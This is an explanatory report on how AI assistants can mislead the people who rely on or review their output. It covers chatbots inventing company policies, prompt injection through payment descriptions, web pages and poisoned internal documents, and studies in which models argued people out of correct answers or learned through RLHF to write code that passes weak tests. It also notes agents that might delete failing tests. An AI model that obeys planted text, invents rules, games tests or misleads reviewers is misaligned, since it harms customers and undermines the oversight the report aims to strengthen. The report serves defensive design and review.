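When a payment needs two approvers, deceiving one employee is not enough. But the second approver adds little by only reading the agent's note that the account is verified, since the first approver probably relied on the same note. The second approver should also check the invoice, the order and the record of the phone call. Companies often require a second approver only above a certain amount, which an attacker can avoid by splitting a payment into smaller ones. Applying the threshold to the total paid to each supplier over a month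 prevents this, much as AP2's budget limit does for repeated purchases.

A steered choice can pass all of these controls. If an attacker plants text claiming that the usual supplier has stopped making the boxes, the agent may recommend a real but more expensive supplier. The order, delivery and invoice will then match, the new supplier will confirm its bank details, and both approvers will find nothing wrong with the paperwork. The best chance to catch the problem is before the shop places the order, when the person approving it can compare quotes and call the usual supplier to ask whether the boxes are still available.

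## How does generated text come to pass for official policy?

Generated text can pass for official policy because it reaches readers through a channel they trust and is worded like a real rule. Chatbots at Air Canada and Cursor gave customers rules that the companies did not have, with no attacker involved. An attacker can get the same effect by planting text where an assistant will read it. In a 2026 test, a two-cent transfer caused the assistant run by the bank Bunq to display a false request to log in again. A message's appearance doesn't show whether the rule is real, so readers have to check the policy, its owner and its current version outside the assistant.

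### Rules that the company never had

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights after a grandmother's death. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

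In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, over wrong information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the same website and that customers had no reason to know which part was accurate. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) similarly says that, to a customer, an invented policy in the company's own support channel carries the same authority as a real one.

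Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and asked about the size of the discount. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply for it after travelling. Asking a second source doesn't expose a false rule if the rule never comes up.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so that case may not have involved a language model, but the Cursor case did. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Some wrote to the support address and got a reply from "Sam" saying the logouts were expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI support bot, and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had no such policy. eWeek quotes one reply that described the limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature".

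This invented rule was easy to believe because it explained logouts that users could see for themselves, resembled limits that other software companies impose, and came from the official address under a human name. The real cause of the logouts was a bug that appeared on slow connections. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions as the news spread. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, Anysphere refunded the developer who had raised the problem and began labelling AI replies.

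Companies don't always bear the cost. Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints institute for financial services, rejected a customer's claim for €8,159.66 against Bunq, an online bank. Bunq's chatbot had suggested that she move her money to a savings account to protect it from an unwanted direct debit. The account allowed two withdrawals a month, and for over two months she could not use all her money. But right after the suggestion, the chatbot had mentioned that she had two withdrawals left that month.

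Having the correct rule one click away did not protect Air Canada, whereas Bunq's limit appeared in the chat itself. The two bodies that decided these cases apply different law, so the cases don't establish a general rule about who pays.

### The Bunq transfer

Nobody chose the false rules at Air Canada and Cursor, but an attacker could choose one. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. The testers sent a customer account €0.02 and put instructions in the payment's description field. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the list, including the description, and followed the instructions. It then displayed a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

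The attacker needed no access to the customer's phone or password. The message appeared inside Bunq's own app, whereas an ordinary phishing email has to imitate a bank from outside, and the assistant could add details of real transactions. Bunq's filters for planted instructions missed this one because the description, read by itself, looked much like ordinary payment text.

This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme do not report how many attempts it took or how many customers would have believed the request. Their company also benefits when banks worry about this problem. Still, one success shows that a stranger could use a payment to place text in the bank's own channel. Bunq changed the assistant, and Blue41 confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

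Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a related flaw at another bank, where text in an invoice or a payment reference could make the assistant's answer run code in the customer's banking session. The customer's browser acted on the output, so the attacker did not have to convince anyone. The payment version is weaker evidence than the invoice version because the testers repeated some of the planted instructions in their own question. The bank fixed the flaw two days after the report.

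### Planted documents in company search

Many companies have an assistant that searches internal files before it answers, using the retrieval method described earlier for coding assistants. Anyone who can save a file where the assistant searches can add text to its context.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Copilot for Microsoft 365. In its example, a saleswoman at an invented company wants to mislead a director about regional sales. She can't edit the true report, so she saves a false one that shows sales falling instead of rising. The attack failed at first because Copilot presented both reports with links, so the director would probably have noticed the conflict.

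The researchers then added text to the false report instructing Copilot to prefer it, and Copilot left out the true report. When they added more text, Copilot also stopped citing its source. After they deleted the false report, Copilot kept using it for a while because the search index still held a copy. If the director had pasted an answer into a new document, the index would have picked up that document too, and the false figures would have stayed in the index after the original file was gone.

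Copilot has probably changed since 2024, and the experiment used sales figures rather than rules. But an assistant that searches files for sales figures can search them for expense limits the same way.

Newer attacks depend less on giving the assistant instructions. Some use a single document that calls the true answer outdated and the attacker's answer current. The version in *ToxicRAG* (2026) adds a story about why the information changed and cites several supposedly independent authorities. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) studies an attacker who can add only one document and can see neither the model's internals nor the search rankings. In a company, such a document could look like an ordinary policy update. A filter that searches for planted instructions may miss it, as it would miss the false stock notices that steered shopping agents.

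*DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from other firms among the places where an attacker could plant a document. The most closely related experiment on rules is *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), which used 60 policy rules for operating machinery or other physical systems. The planted rules ranked highly for every type of question in the study, so an attacker would not need to know what staff would ask. An attack counted as successful if any planted rule reached the model's context. That is only the first of the five links, and the model might still have ignored the rule.

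Models differ in how easily planted documents mislead them. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which Claude-based systems resisted the attacks much better than others.

### False notices in summaries

A web page can have the same effect as a planted company file if someone asks an assistant to summarise it. *ChatGPhish*, a May 2026 report from the security company Permiso, tested this with pages open in Firefox. ChatGPT summarised the page and then added a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link to click. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page. The summary itself was accurate, which could make the notice more believable.

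In another version, the answer contained a QR code. Scanning it opens the link on the user's phone, bypassing any protection the computer's browser offers against malicious links.

Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026, but OpenAI could not reproduce it from that report. A revised report was first judged out of scope, and OpenAI's disclosure programme later marked it as a duplicate of a known issue. Permiso's timeline ends with publication a month after the first report and lists no fix. Permiso demonstrated the attack on two pages but did not measure how often it worked or whether users clicked.

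### Shared conversations that led to infections

Criminals have already exploited people's trust in ChatGPT. In December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated a Mac infected with password-stealing software. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reports that the Mac's owner had searched Google for ways to free disk space, opened a ChatGPT conversation from near the top of the results, then copied a command from it and run it.

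The conversation was real ChatGPT output on OpenAI's website, but an attacker had produced it and made it public with the sharing feature. Kroll, another security company, traced a second infection to a ChatGPT session in the victim's browser history. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a shared conversation disguised as an installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a warning from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity service, describes a shared page with a false notice that ChatGPT was unavailable and a link to malware disguised as the desktop app.

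As in OWASP's example of the marketing emails, these attackers prompted the model directly, but other people acted on the output.

Huntress attributed the conversations' high ranking to manipulated search results. Kaspersky found paid advertisements, and Google told IT Brew (2025) that it had suspended the advertisers' accounts, so at least some of the attackers had bought their placement. None of these reports estimates how many people saw the pages, so the share who ran the commands is unknown.

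Kaspersky points out that a line above the conversation identified it as a copy of a chat with an anonymous user. A careful reader could have worked out from this that OpenAI had not written the guide, but someone unfamiliar with the sharing feature could easily have overlooked the line. Kaspersky also found that ChatGPT usually warned users who pasted such a command into a new chat and asked whether it was safe. It probably helped that the new chat did not contain the attacker's earlier prompts.

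### Why the signs of authority prove little

Readers in these cases had reasons to believe what they read. Five cues recur, and each is evidence of something, but none shows that a rule exists.

| Cue | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official channel | The company's own software or website displayed the text | Who supplied the content |
| Clause number | The text has the form of a rule | Whether the clause exists and has that meaning |
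| The user's own details | The assistant can read the user's records | Whether the company made the request |
| House style | The model can imitate the company's documents | Whether anyone at the company approved the text |
| Confident tone | Almost nothing | Whether any source supports the claim |

A cue is evidence for a rule only if it appears less often when the rule is false. Probability theory expresses this with odds:

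odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | the rule is real) ÷ P(cue | the rule is false)

Every answer from a bank's assistant appears in the bank's app, whether it is right or wrong. The probability of appearing there is therefore 1 in both cases, so an answer's presence in the app rules out a forged email but doesn't change the odds that the answer is right.

Clause numbers used to be somewhat better evidence that a rule was real. A colleague who misremembered a rule would probably be vague about where to find it, but a model can attach a precise number to an invented rule as easily as to a real one. A clause number is still useful because the reader can look it up.

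The five cues all come from one model and one screen, so they aren't independent reasons to believe a rule, though together they can seem to be. A single planted sentence can produce an answer in the official app, in house style, with a clause number and the customer's name. A rule exists because someone with the authority to make it adopted it and nobody has withdrawn it. The evidence for that is in the company's records, and none of the cues depends on them.

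### Checking a clause that waives the second signature

Suppose the online shop requires two approvers for any payment above $5,000. A clerk has an $18,000 invoice due today, and the second approver is travelling. The clerk asks the company's assistant what to do. The assistant answers that clause 7.4 of the payments policy allows payment without a second approval when the supplier is established and a delay would interrupt deliveries.

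The clerk should start by opening the payments policy from the company's policy library. Following the assistant's link or asking it to quote the clause is not enough, because both could lead back to the same planted text. If the policy ends at clause 7.3, the assistant has invented the rule, and if clause 7.4 covers refunds under $50, the assistant has misreported it. The clerk also needs to read the definitions, since "established supplier" might mean a supplier the finance director has put on a list.

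If clause 7.4 does contain the exception, the document could still have been planted, so the clerk checks its version and owner against the company's register of policies, which only a few people can edit. The register lists version 5, owned by the finance director and in effect since January. The file the clerk opened is labelled version 6, and according to its history, a sales employee's account uploaded it last Tuesday. That is strong evidence that the file is not valid policy. The name and date on its cover page can't confirm that it is valid, because whoever wrote the clause could have written those too.

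Even if the version and owner match, the clerk should confirm an exception this unusual with the finance director through another channel, such as the phone number in the staff directory, before using it. This can catch a drafting mistake or an attacker who has taken over the director's account or altered the register.

It is better to ask "What do I need before I can pay $18,000 with one approver away?" than "Clause 7.4 lets me pay this, doesn't it?", because a busy director could say yes to the second question without looking anything up. Even a conversation with the right company can miss the point in dispute, as Moffatt's call did.

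The checks are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. Opening the policy takes a minute or two and is enough to expose an invented clause. If any check fails or the director can't be reached, the ordinary rule applies and the payment waits for a second signature. If the exception is real, it removes only the second signature, and the clerk still has to match the invoice and verify the bank account.

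A clerk who finds a false clause should report the question, the answer and the file. Other employees may be getting the same answer, and *ConfusedPilot* showed that an assistant can keep using a file for some time after it is deleted.

### Designing assistants that don't write the rules

Few employees will make three checks for every answer, so the assistant should be designed to make false rules harder to produce and easier to spot. The most direct way is to stop the model from wording rules. The model identifies the question's topic, and ordinary software inserts the approved text from the policy register without changes. If the register has no matching rule, the software tells the user so and passes the question to a person. With this design, Cursor's bot would have had no device limit to quote, and Air Canada's customers would have read that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

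Fixed wording prevents the model from inventing or rewriting a rule, but the model could still select the wrong one. The wording is also only as reliable as the register it comes from. An assistant should therefore answer policy questions from a collection that only the policies' owners can edit, and not search shared folders, emails or the open web for the answers.

Each rule also needs a link to the controlling text, the version that the company will enforce. The software should take this link from the register, because a citation that the model writes can disappear, as it did in *ConfusedPilot*, or lead to the planted file. Air Canada's experience also shows that a link can't make up for a wrong answer, so the answer itself has to contain the conditions that matter, such as a deadline or a limit on withdrawals.

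Labelling sources lets readers distinguish the company's text from a stranger's. Bunq's app could have displayed the payment description in its own box with the sender's name, and ChatGPT could have labelled the security notice as text from the summarised page. The software, rather than the model, has to track where text came from, because a model that has followed planted instructions may also mislabel its sources. The label also has to be next to the claim it concerns, since people evidently missed the line above the shared ChatGPT conversations. *ToxicRAG* mentions defences that trace suspicious sources or compare documents but does not test them, so it does not show how well they would stop a single convincing document.

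Blue41 recommends that assistants should not freely generate links or ask for credentials. A bank can go further and never let the assistant ask a customer to log in, enter a code or confirm a password. When the bank needs a new login, the app opens its standard login screen, which no model writes or controls. The app can also block outside links in the assistant's answers and replace any text that looks like a login request with a fixed warning.

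Such a block will sometimes miss an unusually worded request, so customers need to know the rule as well. If a bank tells them its assistant will never ask for a password, they can recognize a false request however convincing it looks. This works only if the bank follows its own rule, because customers will have no reason to doubt a false request if the real assistant sometimes asks them to log in.

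## How far can a persuasive explanation move a human reviewer?

A persuasive explanation can lead many people to abandon a correct answer, even one they were almost certain about. In one 2026 experiment, 38% to 48% of people gave up such an answer after a short chat with a model when they had no feedback on its earlier advice. Explanations help when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out again. Otherwise they tend to make people accept right and wrong answers alike. When a model had explained a claim wrongly, people who read only its explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read only source passages. Reading the passages took two and a half times as long.

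### Arguing people out of a right answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rate their confidence. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it.

The third of four experiments had 420 students. Each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. On the four earlier questions, the model had been either always right or always wrong, and some students were told the correct answer after each one. Other students never chatted with the model and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

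| Form of advice | Switched to the wrong answer after four good pieces of advice | Switched after four bad pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Only about 3% would have switched by chance. The 67% figure is the most worrying for downstream abuse, because the model in that group was in much the same position as an assistant that has been reliable for months and then passes on one planted flaw. Feedback protected students from a bad adviser but made a good one more persuasive when it was wrong. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so the students apparently learned nothing from four bad pieces of advice.

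Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, compared with 17% for hints. The hints gave no reasons, so this gap combines the effect of an argument with the effect of being able to discuss it. A pull request description gives reasons but doesn't allow discussion, so its effect probably falls between the two, unless the reviewer discusses their doubts with the assistant that wrote it.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. The 263 people receiving advice had feedback throughout and began the last question about 90% confident. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and the human persuaders 33%. Of the people who chatted with GPT-5, 94% recognised it as an AI, so knowing they were talking to an AI did not protect them. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well be more persuasive.

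*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which the human persuaders had more reason to try hard. Of 1,242 participants, 354 earned money by steering a quiz-taker towards an assigned answer, and the quiz-takers earned money for correct answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a paid human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When the persuaders argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers.

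Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. Quiz-takers who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, so people had many chances to catch it. Reviewers have far fewer chances to catch an attacker who shapes one output in a thousand.

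### What the explanation adds

A wrong answer can mislead people even without an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the answer separately from the effect of the explanation. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, wrongly about half the time, and people could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the label, while others also read an explanation written by GPT-3.

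A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. The label therefore accounted for about 70% of the shift in belief. A reviewer who never reads the assistant's reasoning can still be misled by a one-line claim that a change is safe.

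Deceptive explanations also moved ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may partly be because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move towards it after an honest explanation. The trivia results deserve some caution, since an example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are bright orange.

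People were less convinced by explanations that didn't logically support the label, at least for false headlines. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation, though the study did not test their actual knowledge.

An explanation can have an effect without forceful language. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

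None of the styles noticeably changed accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the prediction significantly more often than no explanation did, and much of the increase came from wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style had no clear effect on how often people followed the prediction, but it slowed them down. A calm technical note may therefore be at least as risky as an obvious sales pitch, and a reviewer watching for pushy language could miss it.

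### Training that rewards approval

Models can become more convincing without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. They used it to train two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

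The training barely improved correctness, but it made wrong outputs harder to spot. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before the training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward.

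Of the two results, the programming one is closer to code review. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write tangled programs that passed easy tests and failed harder ones. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Yet the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the earlier model's program failed early, so the evaluators could tell it was wrong.

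The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. However, there were only ten students, the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the reward for programming was deliberately weak. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less. Current models are trained differently and more extensively, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but people still judge much of what models write by whether it looks right.

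The reading task also gives some idea of how well people review reports. The trained model invented statistics and picked quotations that seemed to support its answer, and one evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Even people who checked the passage could be misled, because they would find the quotations there even if the model had taken them out of context. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes could only spot-check them. A compliance officer reviewing a long report on a deadline may also only spot-check it.

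AI reviewers are not a dependable substitute for human reviewers, and *BadScientist* (2025) examines the risk that they will accept convincing but unsound research papers written by other models. Someone reviewing a report can trace a few of its central figures to the original records. The reviewer should choose which figures to check, because an author could select ones that match those records.

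### When explanations help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, even though explanations are supposed to reduce over-reliance on wrong answers by exposing bad reasoning. Its experiments used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations also increased reliance on both correct and wrong answers from language models, though people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

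Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that the effect of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to check. If checking it takes as much work as doing the task, people will often skip the check. In a reading test, for instance, checking the AI's argument means reading the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question.

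In one experiment, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, so they could spot a mistake by noticing where the line crossed a wall. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the AI in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in the small and medium ones, which people could solve without much trouble.

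The same route written out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving the answer alone, because people had to trace every step. When the software changed the line's colour after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

An assistant's note on the online shop's order-lookup function could work like either kind of maze explanation. The reviewer can check the note in seconds if it names the exact line where the surname enters the query, but has to trace the code if the note is a paragraph about following good database practice.

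### Remedies and their cost

Several remedies are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes three, in which people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or choose whether to see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such measures reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. They most helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Vasconcelos and colleagues note two drawbacks: people also followed correct advice less often, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

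A good argument can still change a reviewer's mind after they have made a decision. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had all recorded an answer and a confidence level before they talked to the model, and many still switched. Those experiments had no group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat. A reviewer would probably be harder to sway after writing down a specific finding, such as "line 2 joins the surname to the query", because the assistant would then have to explain that line. Doing this takes roughly as long as an unaided review.

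In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested several other remedies in one experiment. They split 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 difficult claims as true or false. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
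|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

The people who saw only the passages were like a second reviewer who gets the evidence without the argument. When the explanation was wrong, they did 19 points better than people who saw only the explanation. Showing people both seemed to remove more than half of that advantage, though the groups were so small that the drop from 54% to 43% could be chance. At the shop, such a reviewer would see the changed code and the surrounding project but not the assistant's description. Some teams similarly withhold the author's text from an AI reviewer.

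This protection takes time. People spent about 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 1.0 minute with an explanation and 2.7 minutes with both. Suppose an attack makes one explanation in 100 false and these rates apply. Reading the passages instead of the explanations for all 100 claims would take about two and a half extra hours and raise the chance of a correct verdict on the claim with the false explanation by 19 points. That is roughly 13 extra hours for each additional attack caught. Evidence-only review therefore makes more sense for a change to the login system or a new supplier's bank account than for every routine edit.

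In the same test, explanations gave better overall accuracy than passages unless the explanations were wrong more than about 30% of the time. A team that measures only average accuracy could therefore choose explanations. But that average is a poor guide to accuracy under attack, because an attacker makes the explanation wrong in the cases that matter.

Asking for evidence that people can check is less drastic than withholding the explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people could easily open the evidence behind an AI's verdict on a claim. They used it throughout the study, but less often when they also had a written explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, explanations did not increase over-reliance in this setting, and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading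 explanations. Si and colleagues had shown people up to ten long paragraphs, so easier access to the evidence may explain the better result. The evidence has to come from a source that the attacker can't edit, and the reviewer needs to see enough of it to notice what a quotation leaves out.

Showing people an argument for the opposing side as well raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the explanation was right. The model can invent facts to support whichever side is false. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third for wins, while its opposing argument correctly put him fifth. Sometimes it didn't argue the assigned side, and people took that as a sign of which answer was right. In an attacked project, a model that has read the planted text might write a weak opposing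 argument, so a separate model or a person should write it from clean material.

### From quizzes to security and compliance review

These experiments provide stronger evidence that explanations can mislead reviewers than of how often this will happen. A professional reviewer can run the code, ask a colleague or take another day, and has more at stake than a quiz-taker. On the other hand, wrong advice was far more frequent in these experiments, as in some of the approval experiments, than attacks are in ordinary work. Reviewers also rarely get prompt feedback. A developer who approves the shop's flawed query may not learn of the flaw until someone steals the data, and may never learn that the assistant's explanation was false.

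The models in the persuasion experiments were also told to win the argument. An attacker who plants a line in a project file may get only a bland sentence from the model claiming that the input is safe, which could be less convincing than a tailored conversation. The programmers in Wen's study worked on actual code, but they were looking for wrong results in programming puzzles, not security flaws.

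The effect of effort probably carries over best, because it depends on how much work a check takes, whatever the subject. Many compliance claims, such as the one about clause 7.4, are easy to check, so an explanation with an exact reference should help. Verifying that every page of an application checks the customer's permission takes much more work, since the reviewer has to look at every page. An explanation saves little of that work unless it comes with an automatic permission test for each page.

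## How do the checks combine, and how can a team test its own review?

Several checks together catch far more flaws than any one of them, but only if they miss different flaws. Three checks that each miss a third of flaws let through 1 in 27 if their misses are independent, and 1 in 3 if they all miss the same ones. Checks tend to fail together when they use the same model, rely on the same misleading description or face the same deadline. A team can test its own review by planting known flaws in the material and counting how many are caught, though even if the review catches all 30 planted flaws, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. NIST, OWASP and six national cyber agencies recommend various kinds of review but set no minimum catch rate.

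### Independent and shared misses

Suppose the online shop runs a scanner, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer on every change, and any one of them can block it. For illustration, each misses a third of planted flaws. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 3.7%.

If all three miss the same flaws, the share is 1/3, and the shop gains nothing from the extra two checks.

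Real checks usually fall somewhere in between, because some flaws are hard for every check to catch. Imagine 100 planted flaws, of which 30 are subtle, such as missing permission checks. Each check misses 27 of the subtle flaws and 6 of the other 70, so it still misses 33 of the 100. Even if the checks' misses are otherwise independent, about 22 flaws get past all three (30 × 0.9³), and nearly all of those are subtle. A team that multiplied the overall miss rates would have expected fewer than four (100 × 0.33³).

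In two experiments described earlier, the checks' misses overlapped more than chance would predict. The three screens in *Hidden in the Comments* would together have missed about 15% of the flawed code if their misses had been independent, but they missed 22%. In Anthropic's approval test, people were worse than usual at catching the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. A team considering a new check should therefore ask how much it catches of what the others miss.

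An attacker can also try more than once. Against a miss rate of 1 in 27, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is

1 − (26/27)¹⁰ ≈ 31%.

If the stronger review lets 22 flaws in 100 through, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. The attacker may do better by noticing which kinds of flaw reviewers reject and switching to another kind. But the review would catch most of the tries, and each catch is a chance to stop the series. A team can, with little effort, look for several flaws that trace back to one contributor or one file.

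### The same model

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when a code-writing model and a reviewing model come from the same family, their joint miss rate approaches the miss rate of either one alone, because they share an architecture, training data and training rewards. The argument is theoretical, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports it with measurements of how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

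Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, so a team that picks the best models from two companies may get less independence than it expects. But better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of flaws that both miss could still fall.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Exam questions often include one tempting wrong option, so the 87% figure may not apply to code review.

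The voting rule matters even when misses are independent. If the shop blocked a change only when at least two of its three checks flagged it, it would catch 74% of planted flaws, compared with 96% when one flag is enough. But blocking on one flag also stops more harmless changes. If each check wrongly flags 5% of them, that rule blocks about 14%, while requiring two flags blocks fewer than 1%.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. To reduce the chance of missing a flaw, it proposes that several agents must all approve a change, and it recommends using different models and prompts. It acknowledges that a model may overlook the flaws its own family tends to write, and that nobody has fully solved the problem of planted instructions aimed at reviewing agents. Using different models is a sensible precaution, but a team would need to measure how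 often they miss the same flaw before relying on them to replace people.

Checks that work in different ways are more promising. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared AI-written and human C++ code using static analysis, a formal checker and sanitizers, which watch a running program for errors such as misuse of memory, and found little overlap between the methods' findings. The AI-written code did worse than the human code under sanitizers but better under the formal checker. In a much smaller test on five pieces of software, *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found no overlap between the flaws that default scanners covered and the design flaws that a structured review looked for. Low overlap can also come from false alarms that only one tool raises, so the extra findings may not all be useful.

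### The same description and the same deadline

Checks that use different models can still fail together if they all rely on the same misleading description. Suppose the shop's pull request includes a misleading claim that the order lookup uses safe queries. The AI reviewer accepts the claim and repeats it in a summary, the human reviewer reads the summary, and a second approver sees that two reviews have passed, so all three approvals depend on the original claim.

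At least one reviewer should therefore work from the code and the original request, without the author's description or the other reviewers' conclusions. The team can combine the findings after everyone has recorded their own. Writing down requirements before the code exists also helps, for example that customers may open only their own orders. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself.

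Tests need the same separation. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a passing test suite gives no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. The agent might delete a failing test, or write one that treats the flawed behaviour as correct. OWASP recommends that people write the tests for login, permissions, input checks and cryptography.

Time pressure can weaken every human check at once. If a release is due on Friday afternoon, the reviewer may skim the change, the second approver may trust the reviewer, and a manager may switch off a scanner rule that is blocking the release. Using another model won't fix this, but the shop could require someone outside the project to approve any override, and hold unfinished reviews of login or payment code until the next working day. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with a full review afterwards.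 An attacker may invent a deadline, so urgency should never be enough to skip a check.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare, so even a good check produces mostly false alarms. For illustration, suppose that 10 of 10,000 changes contain a planted flaw and the rest are harmless. A check with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise

- 10 × 90% = 9 real alerts
- 9,990 × 5% ≈ 500 false alarms.

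Only 9 of about 509 alerts, or 1.8%, would be real. In an actual project, some of the others would point to accidental flaws worth fixing.

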